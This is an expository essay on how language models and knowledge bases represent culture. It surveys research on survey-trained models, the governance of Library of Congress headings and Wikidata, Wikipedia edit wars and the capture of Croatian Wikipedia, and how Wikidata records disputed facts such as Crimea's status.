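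Sensible guessing does not explain some of the errors, however. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents said "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona. The researchers suggest that the models defaulted to a safe middle option, but "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on the paper's own similarity measure. On a question about attendance at religious services, one version of Qwen 3 mostly gave an answer that only 6 percent of people had chosen.

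Training can also make a model worse at representing particular groups. For the group of Nigerian respondents that the models matched least well, Qwen 2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Three of the six models improved on this group after training on all 14 countries, but all six got worse when the training data left out the United States and Australia, so Western data doesn't explain the declines.

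### Do models overstate agreement without such training?

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared agreement among people with agreement among models for ten countries. They used cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that estimates how far one shared set of answers accounts for the pattern of agreement in a group. For each country, they gave ten models six different prompts, which produced 60 sets of answers.

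On corruption, the models' shared answers matched the people's on 80 to 88 percent of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. On average, the models agreed more than people did in 10 of the survey's 12 domains in the five ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 domains in the five more uniform ones. On happiness, however, people agreed more than the models did. Ten models trained on similar text might agree for reasons unrelated to the country, so these results don't prove that any one model misrepresents it.

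Models also seem to understate differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) bases this conclusion on a comparison of models with survey data from 90 societies.

Better alignment may not have to reduce diversity. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to answer 223 survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, without training them on survey data. Alignment and diversity were almost unrelated across the models (r = −0.12, 95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to 0.37). No model matched the human reference's diversity score of 44.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 25.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 28.4.

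Xu and colleagues also tried using different models for different countries. One such combination scored 3.2 points higher on diversity and 1.2 points higher on alignment than a comparable single model. The loss of diversity therefore seems to result from this kind of training more than from a limit shared by all models. However, their human reference uses only each country's majority answers. A system could reach 44.1 while erasing the differences within countries, by giving every Brazilian one answer and every Nigerian another.

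### Is a country the right unit?

All these methods attach answers to countries, but people in one country can live very differently. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compared answers to questions about everyday customs in five regions of India and found that all five agreed on only 39.4 percent of the questions. For the rest, no single entry about "India" would fit every region.

A country label can also cover the wrong people. The World Values Survey samples residents, so its data on Japan can include a Brazilian who lives in Osaka but not a Japanese person who lives in Chicago. An entry that presents these answers as what "the Japanese" believe describes a different group from the one surveyed.

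The practical reason for using countries is that survey teams draw national samples, and a person who asks a chatbot about table manners is more likely to mention a country than a caste or an income bracket. Country labels are also informative. In the test with the Indonesian birthday party, naming the country was enough to improve the models' advice. Arif and colleagues also checked whether countries that a model represents in similar ways gave similar answers in the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.52 for the three models, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance.

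Ethnic diversity alone doesn't seem to determine where country labels fail. Pothugunta and Lalor found a clear difference between their diverse and uniform countries in only one domain, happiness, where the models came closer to the human level of agreement in the diverse countries. Each group had five countries, so they could have missed smaller differences.

Breaking a national sample into smaller groups leaves too few respondents for precise estimates. If 1,200 respondents split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A province with 5 percent of the population would supply about 60 of them, for a margin of about 13 points. Dividing those 60 by sex and three age groups leaves about 10 people per group and a margin of about 31 points. With so few people, researchers can't tell a 55 to 45 split from its reverse. Provincial entries therefore require larger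 samples or sources designed for the purpose, such as the IndoCulture test for Indonesia.

OG-MAR gets around the shortage by looking for similar people instead of filling every cell. But five respondents are too few to show how opinion divides within a group, and they may not all live in the right country, because the software compares whole demographic descriptions. Seo and colleagues didn't test a version given only the person's country. A direct test would be to predict the same people's answers from country alone, then add region, religion and education one at a time and measure how much each improves the predictions.

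Regions may have the same weakness as countries. *Common to Whom?* did not compare religions, castes, men and women, or cities and villages. Any of these differences could be larger within an Indian region than the differences between that region and its neighbours.

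## Who decides what the categories are?

A knowledge base that files every norm under "India" has no place for a custom found in only one region until someone adds that region as a category. In research projects, a small team usually chooses the categories, as OG-MAR's seven reviewers did. Systems that thousands of people share need rules for choosing them, because some users will object to the result.

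Categories also affect what a search finds. The US Library of Congress maintains a list of subject headings, which are standard phrases for what a book is about. If one author writes "soda pop" and another writes "soft drink", the list makes one phrase the heading and refers readers to it from the other, so that they can find all the books together. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the Library's training course that a wrong heading can make an item "disappear". Software that searches by similarity of meaning depends less on headings, but a search restricted to one country still finds only the entries that somebody filed under that country.

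In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and that people stop noticing the choice once the system is part of their routine. Their examples range from the International Classification of Diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, which determined where people could live and whom they could marry. Library headings have much milder effects, but they are just as easy to overlook, because a reader whose search finds nothing can't tell that the library has filed the right book under another word.

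### How a library heading changes

Until the second half of the twentieth century, only the Library's own cataloguers could propose a heading. Now partner libraries can too, and members of the public can email suggestions. A proposal must include evidence that works on the topic exist and that they use the proposed words for it. Librarians call this evidence literary warrant. The Library publishes a list of proposals each month and takes comments for about a month before its policy specialists decide. They accept most proposals and publish their reasons for turning down the rest.

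The published process has no appeal stage, so a librarian whose proposal fails can only argue informally or propose again. Proposing again sometimes works, as with "White privilege", which the Library rejected in 2011 and 2016 but accepted a version of in 2022. In 2024 it rejected "White flight", a common term for white residents leaving an area as it becomes more racially mixed. The specialists said that no established pattern of headings combined a migration with its social cause, and that starting one might conflict with a rule requiring neutral language. Librarians on a mailing list replied that "Amenity migration" already combined the two. According to Bailund and colleagues, the Library neither answered them nor changed its decision.

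The rule does not define "neutral" except by adding the word "unbiased". The Library had used the same reasoning in 2008 to reject "Water scarcity", because the existing heading "Water-supply" requires no judgement about how much water there is. A reader interested in shortages therefore has to search through all the works on water supply, or guess which other headings to combine with that one.

Bailund and colleagues examined rejections from 2005 to 2024 and argue that the Library's idea of neutrality has kept many topics about prejudice off the list. Their examples suggest that the Library applies the rule unevenly. However, a collection of rejections can't show whether proposals on these topics fail more often than others, and the Library has accepted some changes of this kind, such as replacing "Slaves" with "Enslaved persons" in 2023.

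A heading's position in the hierarchy also matters. The people who proposed "Blackface" placed it under "Racism in popular culture". The Library approved the heading but moved it under "Impersonation", so a reader browsing the headings under racism won't find it.

### The dispute over "Illegal aliens"

In 2014, students at Dartmouth College found the heading "Illegal aliens" while doing research and began a campaign against it, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016). The Library of Congress rejected a proposal to change the heading that year. In March 2016, after the American Library Association backed a similar request, the Library announced that it would replace the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". It planned to revise about 6,900 catalogue records.

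Some members of Congress, which funds the Library, objected. In April 2016, Representative Diane Black introduced a bill to block the change, and it soon had 35 cosponsors, all Republicans (C&RL News, *Washington Hotline*, 2016). Four days after she introduced it, a House subcommittee responsible for the Library's budget instructed the Library to keep, as far as practicable, headings that reflect the wording of federal immigration law. Leaders of the library association replied that the terms had become derogatory when applied to people. They argued that headings should follow current usage, and noted that the Associated Press had stopped using "illegal alien".

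In May the Library opened a public survey on the change and promised a decision later that year, as infoDOCKET (2016) reported. It then shared no public information about the heading for five years, according to the American Library Association's *Resolution on Greater Transparency in the Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2021).

The Library finally adopted new headings on November 12, 2021. It kept "Noncitizens" from the earlier plan but chose "Illegal immigration" instead of "Unauthorized immigration". In *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021), the American Library Association's president welcomed the end of "dehumanizing" terms. Other librarians criticised the Library for keeping the word "illegal". An association committee had recommended "Undocumented immigrants".

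Five days after the decision, Republican senator Ted Cruz of Texas and his colleague Mike Braun wrote to the Librarian of Congress to object (Cruz, 2021). They argued that an index should use the vocabulary of the works it covers, and that "illegal alien" appears 33 times in the main immigration statute, more than any similar term. They also cited a 2017 instruction from Congress that the Library consider the wording of current law, among other sources, before changing a heading. In their view, the Library could have kept the old heading and added newer terms as cross-references.

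The senators and the librarians both appealed to usage, but they used different evidence. Statutes and older books support "illegal alien", while changes in journalism support replacing it. The senators also quoted the Library's admission, in its own report, that its usage data showed no clear trend. If a catalogue's software follows cross-references, a reader can type either term and reach the same books. The argument was therefore more about which words the library should use as its own than about whether readers could find the books.

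The change did affect searches in another way, because it redrew a category. "Illegal aliens" described a group of people, and it was replaced by "Illegal immigration", which describes an act, and "Noncitizens", which also covers people who live in a country lawfully. The Library of Congress' *Illegal immigration* record tells cataloguers to assign both headings to a work about people who immigrate illegally. A reader who wants books about these people now has to combine the two headings, because each is too broad by itself.

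### Five years for one heading, eight days for another

In late 2024, the Library published a proposal to rename "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" as "Gender-critical feminism". The heading covers feminists who do not accept trans women as women. The proposal called the existing term a slur, while opponents called the new one a euphemism and cited evidence that the old one was more common. The opponents circulated an open letter, and the Library received nearly 400 responses. It initially limited the deciding meeting to 75 participants, but lifted the limit after complaints. It rejected the proposal in January 2025, as *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action* recounts. Public comment can therefore affect decisions, although the number of responses partly reflects how well each side organises.

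A month later, the Library allowed less than a day for comment on heading changes that matched President Trump's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico and Denali, the highest mountain in North America. According to ACRLog's *Library of Congress* (2026), the Library announced the changes on the morning of February 18 and stopped taking comments the same day.

In August 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library of Congress scheduled the new heading on September 3 and approved it on September 11. The proposal had no comment period, according to the Library's list (Library of Congress, 2026), which cites a 1947 law on standard place names.

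The Library usually follows the US Board on Geographic Names, so the new names were no surprise. ACRLog objects to the speed of the change and the lack of consultation. It also points out that the Library has departed from the board before, by using "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom".

The previous heading remains as a cross-reference, so a search for Lake Ontario can still lead to the right record. The record also lists the French "Lac des Iroquois" and the Mohawk "Kaniatarí:io" as alternatives. A catalogue can hold many names for a lake that two countries share, but the Library chooses the single name used as the heading.

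Other libraries can ignore the Library's choice, but many import their records automatically from shared systems or commercial suppliers, so they adopt new headings by default. The librarian who writes *Everybody's Libraries* plans to keep "Lake Ontario" in his own catalogue of online books. He can do this because he has written software that converts between his headings and the Library's. Few libraries could maintain their own list, and a shared list also makes it easier to exchange records and search several catalogues at once.

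### Scientists and volunteers

In 1998, a consortium of biological databases began the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Anyone can request a new term or a correction on a public website, where others can follow the discussion. The consortium's editors decide, often with advice from specialists. Someone who disagrees can add evidence to the discussion or open another request. The editors mark retired terms as obsolete but keep their identifiers, often with a pointer to a replacement, so that older data remain readable.

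When biologists disagree about a term, they can often appeal to experiments, but no experiment could settle whether "illegal" or "undocumented" is the better word. A cultural knowledge base could still copy biologists' practice of keeping retired categories, so that users could see how an earlier version described a group.

Volunteers make these decisions in Wikidata, the open database that supplied many of SCALE's dishes and garments. Wikidata has more than 100 million items, such as people and places, and over 10,000 properties, which are the relations in its triples. Anyone can edit an item, but adding or removing a property requires a discussion. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes how these discussions work.

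An editor who wants a new property explains why it is needed and gives examples, and other editors vote for or against it. If they agree, a volunteer with special rights creates it. Editors who find an existing property redundant or confusing can nominate it for deletion, which starts a discussion meant to last seven days. For wider questions, such as whether French job titles should have gender-neutral labels, an editor opens a request for comment, meant to last 30 days. An editor who took no part in the discussion then closes it, sometimes without a decision.

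| | Library of Congress headings | Gene Ontology | Wikidata properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | the Library's cataloguers and partner libraries; the public may send suggestions | anyone | any editor |
| Who approves | the Library's policy specialists | the consortium's editors | editors, by discussion and vote |
| What follows a refusal | informal objections or a new proposal | further evidence or a new request | objections to the closure or a new discussion |
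| How a change reaches users | other libraries import updated headings and records | users download a new release | the live database changes at once |

Immediate changes can cause trouble for anyone who relies on the database. During one debate about deleting a property, an editor pointed out that Hungarian Wikipedia was using it to label people's citizenship, so its editors would need a warning and a replacement. Another editor replied that the Swedish and French Wikipedias had templates with the same problem.

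### What Wikidata editors argue about

Koutsiana and colleagues collected all of Wikidata's public discussions up to November 2021, more than 480,000 threads. They chose property proposals, deletion debates and requests for comment for closer study because these had the most posts and participants per thread. They drew 23 threads at random from each type, 69 in total. One researcher read these and looked for opposing opinions, emotional language and cultural sensitivity to decide which were controversial.

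| Type of discussion | Controversial threads, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Property proposals | 2 |
| Deletion debates | 7 |
| Requests for comment | 12 |

Of the 69 threads, 21 (30 percent) were controversial. This overstates how common controversy is, because the sample gave equal weight to the three types of thread even though property proposals are by far the most numerous. Weighting by the number of threads of each type gives about 11 percent.

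Of the 21 controversial threads, 20 involved how to organise knowledge, and only four concerned whether something was accurate. In one thread, editors argued about the difference between the properties "developer" and "programmer". In another, they argued about whether Find a Grave, a volunteer-written website, is reliable enough to support a date of death. That discussion lasted six months and drew 73 posts from 17 editors.

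The researchers also found that 38 percent of the controversial threads were disagreements about a particular edit or property, and 52 percent were about procedure. Editors argued most often by giving a counterexample, usually a similar case or an existing policy. This favours people who know Wikidata's rules. Someone who knows a lot about a region's customs but little about Wikidata could easily lose an argument about how to record them.

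Controversies didn't often become conflicts, by which Koutsiana and colleagues mean angry or personal exchanges. About 30 percent of the controversial threads contained a minor conflict. Each involved two editors and lasted two to four posts, while the other participants continued the discussion. The researchers suggest that these debates stay calm because a proposal needs agreement before anything changes, whereas editors of a Wikipedia article can keep overwriting one another.

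Calm discussion did not always produce a decision. Thirteen of the 21 controversial threads ended without consensus, compared with 18 of the 48 others. A quarter of the participants in controversial threads made reasonable points but posted only once or twice. The sample is small and one person did the coding, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The sample also includes only people who joined a discussion, so it misses anyone who dislikes how Wikidata classifies their community but doesn't know where to object.

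Two or three votes are often enough to create a property, while deletion debates run longer and attract more disagreement. By the time anyone objects, many entries and outside programs may already use the property, so a category that a few people approved quickly can become hard to remove.

### One property for sex and gender

Wikidata has a single property called "sex or gender". Its values for people include male, female, intersex, non-binary, trans man and trans woman. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed entries on 6.5 million people downloaded in August 2026. About 80 percent had a value for this property. Of those, 71.27 percent were male, 28.71 percent were female, and 0.02 percent, or roughly 1,000 people, were non-binary or trans.

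These figures depend on where Wikidata draws the boundary, because it currently treats trans men and trans women as separate from male and female. Suppose Maria, an invented physicist, is a trans woman. Under this model her entry would be:

(Maria; sex or gender; trans woman)

A search for physicists with the value "female" would miss her. The alternative is to give her the same value as other women:

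(Maria; sex or gender; female)

The search would now find her, but this triple alone would no longer help anyone assess how well Wikidata covers trans people.

A separate value makes trans people easier to find and count, and it lets editors record what a biography says about someone. The objection is that it makes "trans woman" an alternative to "female", which excludes Maria from a category she may say she belongs to. It also puts her trans status in the field where other women have only their gender, even if that status has nothing to do with why she is in Wikidata.

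Editors could give Maria both values. Both searches would then find her, but a program that adds up the values would count her twice unless its author had allowed for this. Editors could also split the property into one for sex and one for gender, so that nobody would have to guess which one a value describes. But many sources don't distinguish between the two, editors would have to review more than 5 million existing statements, and programs that read the old property would need changes. A split also wouldn't settle what belongs in each property, since people disagree about how to define sex and gender.

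Privacy complicates all of these options. Recording that someone is trans may expose a fact they don't want published, while leaving it out makes gaps in coverage harder to measure. Kronk notes that privacy concerns limit how far anyone can audit Wikidata's coverage of gender and sexual diversity.

The choice of value barely affects overall statistics. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 non-binary and trans people had the value "female", women's share would still be 28.7 percent. But the choice determines whether Maria appears in a list of women in physics. Editors who disagree with the value in her entry can change it, but changing the category boundary for everyone would take a wider discussion.

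A property can also mislead when editors fill it in for only some people. In Kronk's data, 15,240 people, or 0.23 percent, have a stated sexual orientation, and about three quarters of them are not heterosexual. Kronk points to the common habit of leaving heterosexuality unstated because it is treated as the default. Only 1.2 percent have a stated ethnicity, and the most common value is African American, at 22.4 percent. If a language model used these entries as a representative sample, its output would reflect a population in which most people are not heterosexual and more than a fifth are African American.

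## What do edit wars show about the facts people will not agree on?

Anyone can change a value in a Wikidata entry, and anyone who dislikes the change can undo it. Wikipedia articles work in much the same way. An edit war happens when editors repeatedly reverse each other's changes.

Edit wars matter for cultural knowledge bases because many of these knowledge bases draw on Wikipedia or Wikidata. Fung and colleagues, for example, relied on public editing to settle controversies before they collected material for CultureAtlas. Both sites keep past versions of their pages, so researchers can look for places where public editing has failed to settle a dispute. But a page can be free of edit wars even when people disagree about it, perhaps because hardly anyone edits it or because someone has shut the critics out.

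### How researchers detect an edit war

In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) first looked for identical versions of a page by comparing codes that their software computed from each version's text. Identical texts had identical codes. If version 7 matches version 5, the person who saved version 7 has reverted the person who saved version 6.

A single revert is weak evidence of a dispute, because editors revert vandals all the time. The researchers therefore counted only mutual reverts, in which each of two editors has reverted the other. They also gave more weight to fights between experienced editors, since vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits. Their controversy score is:

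M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

The sum covers pairs of editors who have reverted each other. Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the page, Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made, and "min" takes the smaller of the two. E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. The researchers leave the highest-scoring pair out of the sum, so a quarrel between only two editors scores zero.

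Suppose that two countries claim the same dumpling, and that its invented page has this history:

| Editors who reverted each other | Edits to the page | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Boris | 200 and 120 | 120 (left out as the highest) |
| Boris and Clara | 120 and 45 | 45 |
| Ana and Dan | 200 and 30 | 30 |
| Clara and a vandal | 45 and 2 | 2 |

Five people took part, so the score is:

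M = 5 × (45 + 30 + 2) = 385

Yasseri and colleagues compared scores with human judgements and chose 1,000 as the threshold for a controversial page, so the dumpling falls short. Now suppose that Eva, who has made 150 edits, gets into mutual reverts with both Ana and Boris. Ana and Eva become the highest pair, at 150, and drop out of the sum. Ana and Boris count again, and Boris and Eva add another 120:

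M = 6 × (120 + 120 + 45 + 30 + 2) = 1,902

One more committed editor has made the page controversial.

In January 2010, English Wikipedia had 3.2 million articles. About 12,000 of them scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. These low counts seem to support the idea that public editing usually leads to common ground, but many of the other articles may have had little conflict only because few people had worked on them. The researchers had excluded about 93 percent of all articles because they were very short or had fewer than 100 edits. Of the 223,000 or so that remained, about 5 percent were controversial.

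*Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) mentions an independent comparison that found M to be among the most reliable measures of very controversial articles. But M can miss reverts, because an editor who restores a disputed sentence and also fixes a comma elsewhere creates a new text, which the software does not count as a revert. Automatic programs also revert edits, and researchers must remove their effect to measure conflict among people, according to *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014). Because M almost never falls, a page that settled down years ago keeps its high score.

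Most of the controversial pages either settled after one period of fighting or never settled. On many pages, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. After reading the discussions, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that debates "rarely conclude on the basis of merit". They usually ended when outsiders intervened, people were exhausted, or one side clearly outnumbered the other, so a page can become stable without anyone having changed their mind.

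### Which Wikidata entries editors fight over

Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello (2022), in *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks*, looked for edit wars over single values. They collected the history of items in 89 of Wikidata's most important classes, such as people, countries and languages, up to November 2021. The data covered 443 million revisions to 9.7 million entities, about a tenth of Wikidata at the time.

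The researchers counted an edit war whenever an editor added a value, another edit removed or replaced it, and a third restored it. For example, one editor might enter Ukraine as Crimea's country, another change it to Russia, and a third change it back. But the definition also covers vandalism, such as when a prankster changes a singer's gender and a volunteer corrects it a minute later. The researchers acknowledge that their counts include reverted vandalism but give no separate figure for it.

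The property "sex or gender", whose values editors also argue about in discussions, had by far the most edit wars. "Instance of", which states what kind of thing an item is, came second, and all other properties were well behind. Both properties put things into categories, which people may well fight over more than a date of birth. But both are also extremely common. The data included about 3.9 million people, so even a tiny rate of conflict or vandalism per person adds up to a large total. Editors rarely removed values from entries on people.

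The researchers ranked classes by the average number of edit wars per item, which adjusts for class size. Classes of territory ranked highest. This is better evidence that disputes concentrate there, but it isn't conclusive, because entries on countries also attract more visitors, more edits and probably more vandals. Chemical elements also ranked high, though few people have a political stake in them.

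Automatic counts can contain many false alarms. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) looked for disputes over scientific sources in English Wikipedia articles created since 2018. Their software flagged cases in which at least two editors had added or removed the same publication three or more times within a week. When the researchers checked 100 by hand, only 33 were genuine disputes. Most of the others came from faulty records of who had cited what. After the software discarded cases in which the citation hadn't really changed, 88 out of 100 were genuine. A similar hand check of the Wikidata cases would show how much of the ranking reflects disagreement rather than vandalism.

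### How Wikipedia stops the fighting

The three-revert rule in Wikipedia's edit warring policy bars an editor from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Partial reverts and reverts of different passages count. A first violation usually leads to a 24-hour block. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can also block people who edit war more slowly, including anyone who waits just over 24 hours to make a fourth revert. The rule exempts some reverts, such as those that remove obvious vandalism or badly sourced, contentious claims about living people.

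Administrators can also protect a page, which limits who may edit it. On subjects that Wikipedia has designated as contentious topics, they can impose stricter limits, such as one revert per editor a day. Wikipedia's list, *Arbitration/Active sanctions*, includes both conflicts between Armenia and Azerbaijan and the capitalisation of article titles. The most persistent disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that makes binding decisions, mainly about misconduct.

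Almost all these measures govern editors' behaviour. An administrator who blocks someone for a fourth revert doesn't rule on the text, and "My edits were right" is no defence under the policy. Editors must settle the content themselves on the article's talk page. If they can't, they can ask for a third opinion or invite the wider community to comment. Wikipedia can therefore stop an edit war over a territory without an official body deciding whose territory it is.

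However, punishing an editor can leave the disputed text in place. Editing on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict increased sharply after the attacks of October 2023, and advocates on both sides accuse Wikipedia of bias. In 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained in *Damage Done* that nobody had reviewed the work of editors whom Wikipedia had banned. The organisation has a side in this argument, so its view of which edits are biased needs independent checking. Its complaint about the lack of review is easier to accept, since a ban only prevents further edits.

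In June 2026, Wikipedia blocked its co-founder, Larry Sanger, after he campaigned for reforms to address bias, according to WOC 1420's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). By then, US lawmakers had opened investigations into alleged bias and manipulation on the site. Blocking Sanger did not settle whether he was right about the articles.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

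How well conduct rules work depends on who enforces them. Each language edition of Wikipedia makes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right accounts of history. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, mostly Wikipedia volunteers, to find out why this happened there and not on Serbian Wikipedia. The two editions started in the same month, have similar numbers of readers and use closely related forms of one language.

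The group's control shaped the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp", but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as historians' figures.

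Editors who objected had little chance of keeping up an edit war, because administrators reverted and blocked them. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's work on LGBT subjects was repeatedly deleted over details of language or style. The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators didn't explain how to remove one. The group made decisions in private chats and gave its allies access to the technical data used to detect when one person is using several accounts. One of those allies later fabricated such data.

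Serbian Wikipedia had developed differently. According to one of its founders, in the early days anyone who edited for a month could become an administrator. The edition later adopted rules for removing administrators and required voters to have had accounts for at least three months, which made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts. Its editors were also politically divided. One interviewee estimated that they were split about 50-50 between liberals and right-wingers, and another thought this mixture had kept any one group from taking over.

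Kharazian and colleagues conclude that three conditions together made the Croatian edition vulnerable to capture. It had a large audience for nationalist stories, admitted few outsiders to its leadership, and relied on personal relationships instead of formal rules. They can't tell how much each condition contributed, because they compared only two editions in depth and relied on people's memories. Serbian also has more speakers than Croatian, 7.3 million to 4.9 million, and a larger community is harder to take over.

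The Serbian edition also contained nationalist history. An early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings, and editors then fought over it. On Croatian Wikipedia, by contrast, blocked editors couldn't revert anyone. M only counts a pair of editors if each has reverted the other, so a page can get a low score because one side has been blocked.

By 2020, volunteers had gotten many of the Croatian administrators removed. One editor said the new administrators welcomed his article on Croatia's minority languages, which he thought would have been impossible to write before.

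### Writing about a war while it goes on

The English Wikipedia article on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had more than 50 million views that year. For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Kurek, Budak and Gilbert interviewed 13 experienced editors who maintained articles about the war. The interviewees described heavy disruption from both pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian accounts. Newcomers filled talk pages with complaints and insults. Disruptive editors with more experience did more damage, because they knew Wikipedia's policies well enough to misapply them in favour of their own side.

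Some disagreements were about categories. The box of key facts beside the article lists the countries at war, and editors argued over whether to include countries that had supplied Ukraine with weapons. They could agree on which weapons a country had sent and still disagree about whether sending them made it a party to the war.

Before the invasion, Wikipedia's editors had agreed not to accept most Russian state media as sources. This rule restricts content, because a claim that appears only in those outlets can't enter an article. Administrators also limited editing across the subject to people with more than 500 edits and at least 30 days on the site. The interviewees thought this reduced disruption but didn't end it, and several felt burnt out. They saw no clear evidence that a government had organised the disruption.

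Kurek and colleagues looked for editors who had discussed the article constructively over a long period, so the study doesn't show how newcomers with a legitimate correction saw the restrictions.

Kurek and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of the Russian, Ukrainian and English editions. In all three, editors reverted one another much more often in the week after the invasion, but the rate returned to normal within two weeks. The earlier researchers suggest that editors were reaching agreement and that the new restrictions were taking effect. The revert rate alone can't separate these explanations, because restrictions reduce reverts even if editors still disagree.

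### Does conflict point to error?

If editors removed mostly false values, a developer could treat every removed value as an error. Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello tested a version of this idea with three programs that predict what kind of thing a Wikidata item is. Such programs learn by comparing true triples with false ones, and developers usually make the false ones by swapping in values at random. The researchers tried using values that editors had removed instead. They also tried the opposite, generating random values but never using one that editors had removed, in case it was valid after all. The table shows how often each program's first guess was right, in percent:

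| Source of the false examples | RotatE | TransE | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 8.6 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Removed values | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Removed values, except those from edit wars | 14.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random values, but never a removed one | 16.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 |

Two of the three programs did best when they never treated a removed value as false. All three also did better with removed values when the researchers left out those from edit wars. Vandalism is probably part of the reason, because if a vandal deletes a correct value and someone restores it, the history contains the removal of a true statement. The test covers only one property, and even the best program was usually wrong, but the results give little support for treating removal as proof of error.

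Yang and colleagues found that editors were more likely to dispute highly cited publications and those in high-impact journals. They also found more disputes in the social sciences and humanities, where conclusions often depend on values or interpretation. A dispute over a source is therefore poor evidence that the source is bad.

A lack of conflict is even harder to interpret. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared activity on 80 English articles, half of them on controversial topics, with activity on 20 Arabic articles between 2021 and March 2025. The Arabic articles had fewer reverts and less debate, but also less editing of any kind. Their editors may have agreed more, or there may have been too few editors for disagreements to arise.

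Editors can also reach agreement without involving the people an entry describes. Of Baker and Al Sawadi's observations of the most active editors that included a location, 68 percent were of editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. An entry on a custom in Ethiopia could stay unchanged for years because none of its readers knows enough to object.

People who disagree may also write separate pages. Before the 2022 invasion, the Ukrainian edition had an article called "War in Eastern Ukraine", while the Russian edition called the same events "Armed conflict in Eastern Ukraine". Each title could be stable in its own edition, so a search for reverts would miss the disagreement. Comparing the Croatian article on Jasenovac with the German one would likewise have revealed the problem immediately.

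A developer who takes entries from Wikipedia could still use edit history to decide what to check first. Repeated mutual reverts between experienced editors are a good reason to check an entry. For entries with few such reverts, it would help to know how many people have edited the page, whether administrators have restricted it or blocked its critics, and whether other language editions agree. These checks are possible only where a history exists, and MANGO's entries have none because they came from GPT-3.5 and nobody has had the chance to revert them.

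## How can a knowledge base record a disagreement without settling it?

A Wikidata entry can record a disagreement by holding two incompatible values for the same property, each with its own source. A Wikipedia article has only one title and one opening sentence, so editors who disagree have to fight over the same words. One aim of Wikidata's design is to reduce edit wars, according to *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021). Its editors can argue about whether a source is reliable instead of which value is true. But many programs read only part of each entry, and they may skip the only part that shows the disagreement.

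### How an entry holds two answers

The basic unit of Wikidata is a statement, which is a triple that can carry extra information. Qualifiers add details or conditions, such as a start date, and references give the sources. Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated, which generally decides whether a query returns it.

New statements in Wikidata have normal rank, and several normal statements can all be true. *Help:Ranking* gives the example of Barack Obama, whose entry lists Malia and Sasha as separate values of "child". Editors use the preferred rank for the most current value or the one that best represents a consensus. They use the deprecated rank for errors and for values that people once believed but that were never correct. They should not deprecate a value that used to be true, such as a painting's former location.

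Wikidata's software also creates plain triples, without qualifiers or references, for the best-ranked statements. These are the preferred statements or, if there are none, the normal ones, but never the deprecated ones. Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues give examples from art in *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*. For *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, an attribution to Raphael has normal rank and one to Gianfrancesco Penni has preferred rank, so only Penni gets a plain triple. Another entry describes Giacomo Balla's *Abstract Speed + Sound* as "possibly" part of a triptych. That statement has normal rank and no competing statement, so its plain triple omits "possibly" and records the painting as part of the triptych.

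### Crimea in three forms

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine and much of the world reject the annexation. The entry below shows how Wikidata's format could record this. It is an illustration, not a copy of the live entry:

| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | (Crimea; country; Ukraine) | (Crimea; country; Russia) |
| Start time | 1991 | 2014 |
| Supported by | Ukraine, UN General Assembly | Russia |
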